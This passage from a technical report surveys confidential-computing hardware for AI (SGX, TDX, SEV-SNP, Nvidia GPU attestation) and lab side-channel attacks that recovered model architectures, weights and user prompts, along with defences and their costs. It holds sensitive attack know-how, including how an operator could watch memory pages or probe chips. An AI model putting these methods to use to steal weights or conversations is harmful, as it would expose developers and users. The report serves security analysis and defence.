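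Protecting a whole virtual machine requires trusting more software and more people. The trusted computing base now includes the guest operating system, with its millions of lines of code, and everyone who can log in to it. Schambach and colleagues point to Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a large number of servers. A Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its data. The attestation report would show nothing wrong, because the hardware is genuine and the virtual machine started with the right software.

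EnclaveX adds a module to the guest's kernel that measures the AI application. A separate service releases decryption keys only to an application with the right measurement, and the kernel blocks attempts to write out the application's memory. This restores some of what SGX offered, but it relies on the guest's kernel, so an administrator who found a way to alter that kernel while it was running could get around it.

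### The end of SGX

Intel has announced that it will phase out SGX and focus on TDX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX, and Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) puts the launch of Diamond Rapids in 2027. Intel had already dropped SGX from its Core processors for PCs.

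Intel argued that TDX is easier to deploy and scale than SGX, and that future demand will favour it. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, and few customers want to rewrite an application around an enclave. Intel did not give security as a reason for preferring TDX. Researchers have found many flaws in SGX, but they have also found flaws in TDX.

The loss is limited for AI servers because Nvidia's confidential GPUs work with TDX and SEV-SNP, not SGX. But the quoting enclave that signs TDX reports is an SGX enclave, so Intel will need another way to sign them on processors without SGX. Tom's Hardware mentions improved attestation among Intel's plans for TDX but gives no date.

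### How Nvidia extends the boundary to a GPU

A confidential virtual machine would be of little use for a large model if the weights lost their protection on the way to the GPU. Nvidia added confidential computing to its Hopper generation, starting with the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. Both need a CPU with TDX or AMD's equivalent. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how a GPU joins the virtual machine's protected area:

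1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a private key unique to each GPU into the chip's fuses. It keeps the matching public key and destroys its copies of the private one.
2. The cloud operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. During the reset, the GPU locks its memory and wipes it, so that the next customer finds nothing from the last one. A hardware firewall then blocks outside access.
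3. The GPU starts, and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
4. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at a shared secret even if others can hear every message.
5. The virtual machine sends a random number. The GPU returns it along with measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with an attestation key that the fused key has certified.
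6. A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

In confidential mode, the GPU also turns off its debugging port and the counters developers use to study program performance, because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. The board management controller can still check the card's health, but it can no longer access customers' data.

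The GPU accepts work only after its "ready" switch is set. Nvidia's attestation software sets the switch after a successful check. A user can also set it by hand (Nvidia release notes, 2025) and so skip the check.

The CPU blocks all devices, including the GPU, from reading the virtual machine's private memory. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. The hypervisor can also read the buffer, but the data there is encrypted. Each message has a tag that depends on the key and the contents, and the GPU rejects any message whose tag does not match. Both sides also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so if an attacker records a message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

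This copying takes time. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster method for Blackwell, in which hardware at both ends encrypts the link and the GPU accesses the virtual machine's memory directly. The CPU must also support this method. Intel's version, TDX Connect, is another TDX plan for which Tom's Hardware gave no date.

Large models also need protection on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. In Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, Nvidia leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for the sake of speed. All eight GPUs and the four switches between them belong to a single virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches too. No other customer therefore has access to these links, but someone with the right probe inside the server might. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's marketing page *Confidential AI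 Solutions* advertises protection across all 72 GPUs in a rack of the newer Vera Rubin generation.

### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia's GPUs encrypt the memory itself or only data on its way there, partly because Nvidia's own wording is loose. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on both Hopper and Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean either.

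The Hopper H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, so weights and conversations sit there in readable form. Its designers considered this safe because the memory is in the same package as the GPU, where common tools such as interposers cannot reach the wiring. The firewall keeps the hypervisor out, and the GPU can use its memory at full speed.

In the Blackwell generation, the RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips on the card, outside the GPU's package, and Nvidia states in its release notes that traffic between the GPU and this memory is encrypted. The notes also cover the confidential mode of the B200, the Blackwell chip for large data centres, but contain no such statement about its memory, which is inside the package, as on the H100. Nvidia has not said clearly whether it encrypts this memory on the B200 or the later B300, so a cautious customer should assume that it doesn't.

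An attacker would have to get inside the package to exploit this. That is much harder than clipping a board onto a memory module, but the most capable states might try it.

### Accelerators that do not rely on the CPU

Nvidia's design requires customers to trust Nvidia, a CPU maker, the operating system in the virtual machine and the GPU driver. A few researchers have tried to remove the need to trust the last three.

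Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, added experimental security hardware to an AI chip by the British company Graphcore. The chip has about 900 megabytes of memory spread among its 1,472 cores and no separate memory modules, so unencrypted data never has to leave the chip. A compiler plans all calculations and data transfers in advance. Because the finished program determines everything the chip will do, measuring the program is enough to measure the chip's whole behaviour. But on a GPU, the driver keeps giving instructions while the model runs, so customers have to trust the driver too.

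The design assumes that attackers control the hypervisor, can open the server, and even control the factory once the chip's design is complete. The prototype was weaker than the design because its root of trust was a separate chip on the board and the links between AI chips were not encrypted. Someone with physical access could have tapped both. The chip's memory is also small for language models. A 140-gigabyte model would need either more than 150 chips to hold it all at once or a constant stream of encrypted data from outside.

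*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) uses a more conventional accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910A, and changes only its firmware and software. The model and the user's data arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only after blocking the host's access to the part of the accelerator's memory that it will use. After the calculation, it encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. Thiergart and colleagues call for the same order of steps in their SL5 draft.

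The host's software still sends the accelerator its list of tasks, which leaves another way to attack. Dhar and colleagues give the example of a matrix multiplication, which takes three tasks: copy two matrices to the accelerator, multiply them, and copy the result back. A malicious host could add a task that copies the weights out as well. Ascend-CC therefore checks the list of tasks, and the code for each, before the model starts. *GUARDAIN*, a later version of the work by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, extends the method to training.

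Ascend-CC serves only one customer per accelerator at a time, and its threat model excludes side channels and denial of service. Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich built it on a Huawei chip, just as Graphcore staff helped design the earlier system. Both systems still require trust in the accelerator's maker, but they remove the need to trust the CPU, which matters a good deal if attackers keep finding ways into CPU enclaves.

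### Releasing a key to a rented server

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server with an Intel CPU and one H100. She encrypts the weights on her own machine and uploads them to the cloud operator's storage. She keeps the key in a key broker, a small service she runs elsewhere. She also works out the measurements her virtual machine should have with her chosen kernel, driver and inference engine, and gives them to the broker.

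The operator starts the virtual machine, which creates a new pair of keys and asks the broker for the model key. The broker replies with a random number. The virtual machine then requests a report from the CPU that includes a hash of the random number and of its own new public key. Its GPU driver sets up a session with the H100 and gets a report from it too. If both reports pass, the broker encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key, so that only that virtual machine can decrypt it, and sends it over.

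| Check | What it proves | Whom the developer still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the CPU's report | A key that Intel certified signed the report | Intel, and the chip's ability to keep its key secret |
| CPU measurements | The virtual machine started with her software, with debugging off | Everyone who wrote that software |
| Random number and public key in the report | The report is new and comes from the virtual machine that will get the model key | Her own software, to keep its private key secret |
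| Signature on the GPU's report, and revocation list | The GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip that Nvidia has not revoked | Nvidia, and the chip's ability to keep its key secret |
| GPU measurements | The GPU runs firmware that Nvidia published, in confidential mode | Nvidia, which writes both the firmware and the reference values |

The GPU's report can be relied on only together with the CPU's. A malicious virtual machine could relay a genuine report from a GPU in another building. If the CPU is secure, its report rules this out by showing that the developer's own software opened the session with the GPU and requested the report.

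Nvidia, which appears often in the table, also runs the Remote Attestation Service, which Nertney describes as the main way to check a GPU's report. A developer can run the verifier herself instead, but then she has to keep her list of revoked chips up to date.

Once it has the key, the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again for the bounce buffer, and sends them to the GPU, so the weights are readable inside the CPU for a while. OpenAI's 2024 proposal goes further and would let only the GPU decrypt them.

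If the operator had altered the kernel, the broker would not have released the key. But the operator can still replace the weights file with an older version, and the virtual machine will decrypt it if the developer used the same key for both. Using a new key for each version prevents this.

### Correct code can still be unsafe code

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the developer's inference engine has a bug that lets a specially written prompt run commands on the server, the measurements will still match during an attack. The attacker's commands will run inside the enclave, where the weights are readable. Nvidia says its design for confidential AI servers does not cover vulnerabilities in the application. The design also does not cover network connections between applications, so the applications have to encrypt those themselves.

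In the example, the developer checks the server to protect her weights, but a user who wants to know that nobody keeps his prompts would have to check the developer's software. A program that logs every prompt still has a valid measurement. The measurement helps him only if he can find out what the program does, for instance because the developer has published source code that anyone can build to get the same hash.

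### What the makers promise and what they exclude

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The operating system, hypervisor and other programs cannot read or alter the enclave | The hypervisor and other virtual machines cannot read or alter the virtual machine | As for TDX; the hypervisor also cannot rearrange the virtual machine's memory unnoticed | The host cannot read or alter code and data on the GPU, or on the way between CPU and GPU |
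| Physical attacks | Encrypts memory; excludes interposers | Encrypts memory; excludes interposers | Encrypts memory; excludes attacks on the memory connection of a running server | Covers "basic" attacks, such as interposers; excludes "sophisticated" ones |
| Side channels | Mostly left to the programmer; Intel fixes some processor flaws | Some countermeasures; the rest left to the programmer | Some optional countermeasures; cache timing left to the programmer | Turns off performance counters and debugging; no stated promise on timing or power use |
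| Denial of service | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if it comes from the hypervisor |
| Bugs in the protected program | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The row on physical attacks contains a contradiction, because Nvidia promises a protection for memory modules that its suppliers have declined to guarantee. Nertney and Mandakolathur list among Nvidia's goals that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory cannot leak data or code. Nvidia can keep this promise for the PCIe link, which its own encryption protects. But DDR memory is the CPU's memory, and the same white paper leaves its protection to the CPU makers. Intel does not promise to resist interposers there, and in *TEE.fail*, a 2025 announcement about such an attack, it repeated that these attacks are out of scope.

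Nvidia's white paper also does not explain where "basic" attacks end and "sophisticated" ones begin, apart from the example of interposers. A customer worried about an attack by a technician with an hour to spare cannot tell which category the attack falls into.

Of these exclusions, side channels are the easiest to underestimate. Programmers must prevent these leaks themselves by ensuring that the protected program's timing and pattern of memory use don't depend on secret data. Cryptographers can write an encryption routine of a few hundred lines this way, but nobody has done so for a complete inference engine with its operating system and drivers.

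### From the promise to the product

Specifications are good evidence of what a chip maker intends, but weaker evidence of what a customer will get. They often show which protections a customer can't expect. If AMD excludes an attack, for example, a customer who fears it needs another defence, even if no one has ever carried out the attack.

Products sometimes lack features that papers about them describe. Nertney wrote in 2023 that everything entering or leaving the H100 had to be encrypted, and named NVLink as one of the connections that a thief might tap, but he warned that early releases might not support every claim. The eight-GPU mode that Nvidia later released for Hopper left NVLink unencrypted. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that Nvidia's software replaces worn-out encryption keys automatically, and that a virtual machine could use up to eight Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's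 release notes from the same month show that the Blackwell software then available could not replace keys and allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. Nvidia has since announced support for eight on the B200 and B300.

Sometimes a product has the feature, but it is faulty. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published a microcode update for some Xeon 6 processors with TDX because the processors mishandled overlaps between protected areas of memory. An attacker in system management mode, a processor mode that main-board firmware uses, could exploit the flaw to gain extra privileges. TDX is supposed to work even if that firmware is hostile. Intel rated the flaw high severity.

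A fault in the protection of the signing key is worse, since attestation relies on that key. In April 2026, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher who claimed to have found a key that protects the individual SGX keys of Gemini Lake processors, an older line of cheap PC chips. Intel said TDX was not affected. If the claim is right, someone who recovered a chip's SGX key in this way could in principle sign false reports as that chip, and a remote customer could not tell them from real ones.

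Outsiders can look for such flaws more easily when they know how a chip works, but they mostly don't know how Nvidia's GPUs work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered and incomplete sources. Only the kernel part of the driver was open source, so the researchers modified it to observe how the system behaved. They made educated guesses about some components that they could not reach by experiment. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia.

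## Laboratory measurements of what AI hardware leaks

Chip makers leave it to programmers to defend against most side channels, so customers need to know how much AI programs and chips leak in practice. Researchers have tried to find out since 2018, mostly by attacking their own equipment.

A side channel leaks a secret when the secret slightly changes how a computation runs and an outsider can measure the change. The change is usually much smaller than the noise, so the attacker repeats the measurement and uses statistics to separate the two.

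The American cryptographer Paul Kocher published the first attack of this kind in 1996. RSA decryption works through the private key one bit at a time, and in a simple program each 1 requires an extra multiplication. The total time reveals only roughly how many 1s there are. To find individual bits, Kocher timed the decryption of many known messages. The extra multiplication takes longer for some messages than for others, and the attacker can calculate which. If decryption is slower for those messages, the multiplication took place and the bit is 1. The attacker then moves on to the next bit.

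In 1999, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to extract secret keys from smart cards, the kind of chip found in bank cards, by measuring their power consumption. Transistors draw current when they switch, so a chip's power use depends on the data it handles. The attacker records the power during many encryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and uses the guess to predict one bit inside each encryption. The recordings, called traces, are then sorted into two groups according to the predicted bit. A correct guess leaves a small difference between the groups' averages, while a wrong guess makes the sorting effectively random, so the averages are about the same.

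Averaging n traces reduces random noise by a factor of √n, or a thousandfold for a million traces. Adding noise to a chip therefore slows an attacker but rarely stops one who can keep measuring.

The electromagnetic field around a chip varies with the current, and a probe can pick it up without touching the wiring. Eavesdroppers have used such signals since the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024).

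### Guessing one weight

Correlation analysis, which Brier, Clavier and Olivier introduced in 2004, extends Kocher's method from single bits to whole numbers. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs the attacker knows. A chip usually uses more power to move a binary number with more 1s. For every possible weight, the attacker counts the 1s in the products it would give, then looks for the weight whose counts rise and fall with the measured power.

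Here is a small example with invented measurements and three candidates:

| Known input | Measured power | 1s in the product if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 4.3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Correlation with power** | | −0.86 | **1.00** | −0.27 |

A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The weight is therefore 5. (A weight of 10 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Real attacks can usually break such ties, because the chip adds each product to an earlier total.)

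That running total also makes the attack manageable for a whole layer. A neural network multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds up the products, but the chip does this in steps:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

If the attacker knows the old sum and the input, the weight is the only unknown in each step. Recovering nine 16-bit weights one at a time then takes 9 × 65,536 guesses, or about 590,000. Guessing all nine at once would take about 10⁴³.

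### Recovering a model's architecture

An attacker who wants the weights this way first needs the architecture (the number, type and size of the network's layers). In *Cache Telepathy*, an early experiment, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) ran a spy program on the same Intel Xeon workstation as the victim's neural network. Most of a network's computation is large matrix multiplications, which a standard mathematics library splits into blocks. By probing the shared cache, the program could count the victim's calls to the library's functions, which indicated how large the matrices were. For VGG, an image-recognition network, this cut the possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

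Leaky DNN, from 2020, moved the attack to GPUs. When a spy program takes turns with another program on one GPU, it can measure delays as the GPU switches between them. These delays depend on what the other program was doing. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) reports that the delays revealed architectural details and layer dimensions. The attack could not directly detect shortcut connections, which carry data past several layers and are common in modern networks.

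Both results are now dated, but later attacks don't require the attacker and victim to share a processor. *NVBleed* (2025) describes leaks through NVLink, the connection between Nvidia GPUs. Traffic from one program delays another's, and performance counters on the link show how much data passes. The paper demonstrates five attacks on two generations of NVLink. Two are covert channels, in which the sender cooperates, and three are side-channel attacks, one of which works between separate virtual machines. Blackwell's NVLink encryption hides the data but not its timing or amount. Nvidia's eight-GPU confidential mode on Hopper protects better against these leaks, because no other customer can use the links.

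In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial AI accelerator with a secret internal design, made for cameras and similar devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal, and placed an electromagnetic probe there.

They then worked out the victim's network one layer at a time. A layer can have 5,530 possible configurations, so they built a test network for each one, ran it on the same chip, and recorded one trace. They chose the configuration whose trace best matched the victim's, then kept it fixed while they tested the next layer. Each layer took about three hours. Across 18 real image-processing models, they recovered 99.91 percent of the settings. In one of the few errors, they mistook a layer of 965 nodes for one of 963.

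The attack relied on favourable conditions. The attacker had to hold the device and run thousands of other models on it, which would take about a month for the largest network tested, which had 242 layers. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into the points where the network's branches join. The attack did not recover any weights.

Research on both attacks and defenses for the Edge TPU has continued. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recover the user's input from the chip's electromagnetic signals. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about retrofitting such chips with side-channel protection.

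### Recovering weights

CSI NN, a 2019 attack by Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek, used an electromagnetic probe on microcontrollers, the cheap processors in household appliances. It recovered a neural network's weights and its number of layers and nodes. According to Kurian and colleagues, it recovered the weights on an 8-bit chip but not on a 32-bit one. Microcontrollers are easy targets because they run slowly and do one thing at a time.

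A GPU runs many calculations at once, which blurs the signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) still extracted weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, by placing a probe near capacitors in the board's power supply. They first needed an identical board running a network whose weights they had chosen, to learn when each weight affects the signal.

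The attack targeted the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B0. On the older Jetson Nano, with 16-bit weights, it recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers. This took up to 20 million traces, ten days of recording and a day or two of aligning the traces in time. Each weight then took about six minutes of computing. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, the attack recovered 316 parameters, all in the first layer, using no more than 3 million traces.

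The researchers stopped there because the newer chip multiplies four 8-bit weights by their inputs and adds the products in a single instruction. Only one of the four weights mattered in the first layer, but deeper layers use all four, so an attacker has to guess 32 bits at once, or about 4 billion combinations. An attacker could avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero. That worked on a separate single-layer network, but the researchers had not established whether it works in the deeper layers of a real network.

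EfficientNet-B0 has about 5 million parameters. At six minutes per parameter, the whole network would take nearly 60 years on one machine, though the work is easy to divide among many machines. Horvath and colleagues said that they lacked the resources for this but that a state or a large company would have them. At the same rate, a language model with 70 billion parameters would take about 800,000 machine-years.

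Other researchers have tried to recover model weights from signals that can be measured without a probe. HyperTheft (2024), for example, uses changes in an enclave's encrypted memory.

### Recovering prompts and replies

Prompts are easier to steal than weights because they are short and because words are predictable.

*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on someone who runs a language model on their own PC, perhaps for privacy, and has installed an ordinary-looking app that contains a spy program. The app has no special permissions and never communicates with the model. However, the spy program can open the same model file as the program running the model, and the operating system saves memory by keeping a single copy for both. The file includes a table with one row per token, and the model starts by looking up the row for each token it handles. By timing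 its own reads of the table, the spy program can find out which rows the processor has recently loaded into its cache, and so which tokens the model has just handled.

The cache signal has gaps and false readings, and the tokens of the user's question arrive almost simultaneously, in scrambled order. The researchers trained two more language models to repair the text, one for replies and one for questions. On an Intel PC with five models of 3 to 10 billion weights, the recovered replies differed from the originals by an average of 5.2 percent of characters and the questions by 17.3 percent. The spy needed to observe each exchange only once. The attack worked on all ten programs tested when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine of them when it ran mostly on a GPU. The tenth did its table lookup on the GPU, where the spy could not observe it.

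For questions of around 200 tokens, the recovered text matched only about a third of the original characters, though it usually kept the general meaning. Some of the success came from the reply, because models often repeat the question. In one test, the researchers reconstructed questions with 55 percent similarity from the reply alone, and 76 percent when they added the cache data.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious operator's attack on a better-protected target, a model inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel server with TDX. In some models, most neurons output exactly zero for any given token, and fast serving software skips the weights that those zeros would multiply. The attack exploits this shortcut, because which weights the software reads depends on the text.

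The weights for one neuron fill at least one page of memory. The host can't read the page, but because it helps manage the virtual machine's memory, it can detect when the virtual machine uses a particular page. The attacker can therefore learn which of the watched neurons were active for each token. The attacker then runs a separate copy of the model and tries the most likely next words until one activates the same neurons.

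In principle, 15 neurons could be enough to identify each token, because 15 yes-or-no values have 32,768 combinations and some of the models have vocabularies of only 32,000 tokens. Real neurons are less informative, but monitoring 100 neurons in the first layer was enough for all five models tested. The reconstructed prompts and replies scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2 percent, which a customer could easily attribute to a busy server.

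The attacker needs the model's weights in advance, so the attack works best against services built on open models. Private fine-tuning gave little protection. With 200 neurons, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98. A stricter condition is that the serving software must skip inactive neurons, and do so on the CPU. Two of the models do not normally have many zeros, so the researchers had to create them by discarding the smaller half of the values.

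| Attack | Device | Attacker's position | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy (2018) | Xeon workstation | Program on the same machine | Cache activity during inference | 16 architectures left out of more than 10³⁵ |
| TPUXtract (2025) | Google Edge TPU | Probe at the chip | One trace per candidate, up to 5,530 per layer | 99.91% of layer settings |
| CSI NN (2019) | Microcontrollers | Probe at the chip | Electromagnetic traces | Layers, nodes and, on an 8-bit chip, weights |
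| BarraCUDA (2023) | Nvidia Jetson boards | Probe on the board | Up to 20 million traces | 9,564 parameters of about 5 million |
| I Know What You Said (2025) | Intel PCs | App without special permissions | One exchange | Replies with 5.2% of characters wrong, questions with 17.3% |
| SparSEEty (2026) | Xeon server with TDX | Control of the hypervisor | One exchange | Prompts and replies with BLEU above 0.95 |

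### Uncleared memory and encrypted traffic

Two other leaks also expose conversations, but without statistical analysis of power or caches. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed one of them, LeftoverLocals, in January 2024. GPU cores have a small, fast working memory. Affected GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left there.

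On one AMD graphics card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the GPU ran a task, or about 181 megabytes for a single question to a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers used the leaked data to reconstruct another user's chatbot replies with few errors. Trail of Bits did not find the flaw on Nvidia's GPUs. Unlike most side channels, it can be fixed simply, by having the driver or firmware clear the memory between programs. Apple and Qualcomm fixed some of their devices, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory.

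Whisper Leak, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, exploits network traffic rather than the server's chips. Chatbots usually send their replies a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets, and both depend on what the model is writing. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record these sizes and times.

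The researchers trained programs to recognize one topic, the legality of money laundering, in the traffic of 28 commercial language models. For most of the models, the programs separated this topic from ordinary questions almost perfectly. In a harder test, the researchers simulated an eavesdropper searching for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 of the models, the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

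No chip feature, not even a flawless enclave, would stop this leak, because the information is in traffic that the server has to send. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random amounts of filler to each piece of a reply, which makes the attack much less accurate.

### Why keys leak sooner than models

Because a decryption key is so small, it is a likelier target for a slow side channel than the weights. Suppose the channel leaks 1,000 bytes a second:

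| Secret | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
| Conversation of 1,000 tokens, at 15 bits each | About 1,900 bytes | 2 seconds |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 20 megabytes | Less than 6 hours |
| Full set of weights | 1 terabyte | 32 years |

The table helps explain why researchers have recovered whole conversations but only fragments of models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes a larger model. If the larger model is public, a thief needs to take only the adapter, so a company's private version of an open model is much easier to steal than a model it trained from scratch.

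The rate of 1,000 bytes a second is only an illustration. In the BarraCUDA experiment, extracting two bytes took six minutes of computing. At the experiment's speed, extracting a terabyte would take one machine more than 5 million years.

Large services run copies of the same model on many servers, so an attacker could steal the weights in 12 days instead of 32 years by taking a different part from each of 1,000 servers. An attacker may also accept less precision and take only 4 bits of each 16-bit weight, which cuts the time from 32 years to 8 and often leaves a usable model.

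The biggest change would come from a channel that carries the weights themselves. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites two earlier attacks of this kind. In Hermes, an eavesdropper on the PCIe connection reconstructed neural networks exactly from the recorded traffic. TunnelS used a modified driver to copy the GPU's memory while that connection was idle. A PCIe link can carry around 50 gigabytes a second, so a terabyte could pass in 20 seconds. Confidential computing encrypts this link, but Jain and colleagues say that it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent in delay and that most AI services run without it. Memory-bus interposers also give access to data in bulk.

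Other factors make the weights harder to protect, relative to the key, than the arithmetic suggests. A server may need the key for only a few seconds while it loads the model, and developers can protect it with carefully written encryption code or a separate security chip. The weights stay in memory for months and are used for every answer, so an attacker has far longer to measure them. However, a model loses much of its value within a few years.

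RAND recommends limiting outgoing network traffic at the highest security levels. This limit also slows a spy program that has to send out the data it collects over the network, but it does nothing to stop a person with a probe, who can carry the recordings out on a disk.

### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough protection against timing and cache attacks is secret-independent execution, in which a program's timing and memory use do not depend on the secret.

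Reading the full table every time, instead of only the row needed, should add little overhead to the lookup that Gao and colleagues exploited. The lookup is a shortcut for a matrix multiplication that would touch every row. In Llama-2-7b, the table has 32,000 rows of 8 kilobytes each, or 262 megabytes. The whole model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and the computer already reads nearly all of it for each new token, so reading the full table would add only about 2 percent. The overhead is higher for models with larger vocabularies, and would be nearer 10 percent for Gemma-7b, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

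Blocking the attack by Jo and colleagues in this way would slow the serving software more, because it would have to process every neuron, active or not, and lose a speedup of up to two times. A measure with less overhead is to store the weights in random order in an encrypted file, so that the operator does not know which page belongs to which neuron. But the order stays the same from one request to the next, so an attacker who can send their own prompts could work it out. Programs can keep reshuffling their memory as they run, using a technique called oblivious RAM, but this adds more overhead. Running the whole model on the GPU also defeats this particular attack.

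Secret-independent execution does not help against a probe, because the chip's power consumption still depends on the numbers it processes. Engineers can use masking, which splits each number into random shares and processes them separately, much as in multiparty computation. The chip then never handles the real value, but it has to do at least twice the work. It can also do the multiplications in random order, so that an attacker does not know which weight each measurement reflects. Horvath and colleagues warn that such measures slow execution, which may rule them out for systems that must respond in real time.

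Another suggested defence, with less overhead, is for 16-bit networks. Such a network normally finishes each sum by adding the bias, which is secret like the weights. If the chip adds the bias first, the attacker has to guess it together with a weight, which multiplies the number of candidates by 65,536. When told of the attack, Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

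Padding hides the length or duration of something by making it longer. Padding every message to the maximum length removes the signal but wastes bandwidth and delays replies. Random padding adds less overhead but only makes the signal noisier. It still works fairly well against Whisper Leak, because an eavesdropper sees each conversation only once and cannot average out the noise over millions of repetitions, as an attacker measuring a chip can.

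Fellow tenants are easier to deal with, because the defender can take away what they share:

- Separate copies. A program can load its own copy of the model file instead of sharing one. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this made loading 17 percent slower and used almost a third more memory when two or more copies of the model were running. The operating system may still merge identical pages later, so the administrator has to turn that off too.
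- Partitioned caches. Some Intel server processors can reserve part of the outer cache for one program. Each program then has less cache to work with, and the feature belongs to the Xeon line, not to the PCs in the experiment.
- No shared hardware. A customer who rents an entire server has no fellow tenants on it. This can be expensive for small models that leave much of the server idle, but a large language model often fills all eight GPUs anyway.

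None of these keeps out the operator or a person with a probe.

CloakLM, a system built by Jain and colleagues, is meant to defend against attackers who copy GPU memory in bulk. It shuffles the weights and scatters them across the memory, so a stolen copy is out of order. The researchers report nearly normal speed with Llama and Qwen models. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is fair because the thief still has all the weights in readable form and may be able to put them back in order.

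### From laboratory devices to data centres

The attacks on weights are the hardest to transfer to a data centre. The two Jetson boards have one and eight streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's term for processing blocks, while an H100 has up to 132. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to find the active blocks and might need a probe for each. They also removed the boards' heat sinks and cooled them with a fan. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so it would not run for long that way, and technicians would notice the missing cooling.

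The attacker also has to know the inputs of each calculation. This is easy on a device the attacker owns but harder on a busy server, which processes prompts from many other users together. Mohammadi and colleagues add that varying input sizes, mixed number formats and hardware scheduling make the signal even noisier.

Some differences between these experiments and a data centre help the attacker. Data-centre models increasingly use 8-bit or even 4-bit weights, which leave fewer values to guess, and the operator of a data centre can measure the same model for months. Grouping requests hindered the attack less than one might expect in the BarraCUDA tests, where processing 16 inputs at a time instead of one raised the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. So the experiments don't rule out an attack on a data-centre GPU, but none of them extracted weights from one.

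The attacks on prompts depend more on software than on the size of the chip. Gao and colleagues' attack fails if the GPU does the table lookup, as is common in data centres, and SparSEEty doesn't apply to a service that runs the whole model on GPUs. But both exploit ordinary optimizations that engineers added for speed, and they keep adding new ones. Jo and colleagues warn that any shortcut whose behaviour depends on the text, such as the key-value cache, can leak it. Forough and colleagues list leakage during token-by-token generation among the open problems of confidential computing.

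Whisper Leak needs no such extrapolation, since the researchers recorded the traffic of commercial services.

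## Attacks on enclaves by whoever controls the server's software

Chip makers promise that an operator who controls all of a server's ordinary software cannot read or alter what is inside an enclave, though they exclude most side channels from this promise. Researchers test it on their own machines by modifying the hypervisor, and sometimes the motherboard firmware, and then trying to read or alter a protected program without opening the case. They have succeeded many times, on both Intel and AMD processors.

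### Foreshadow and CacheWarp

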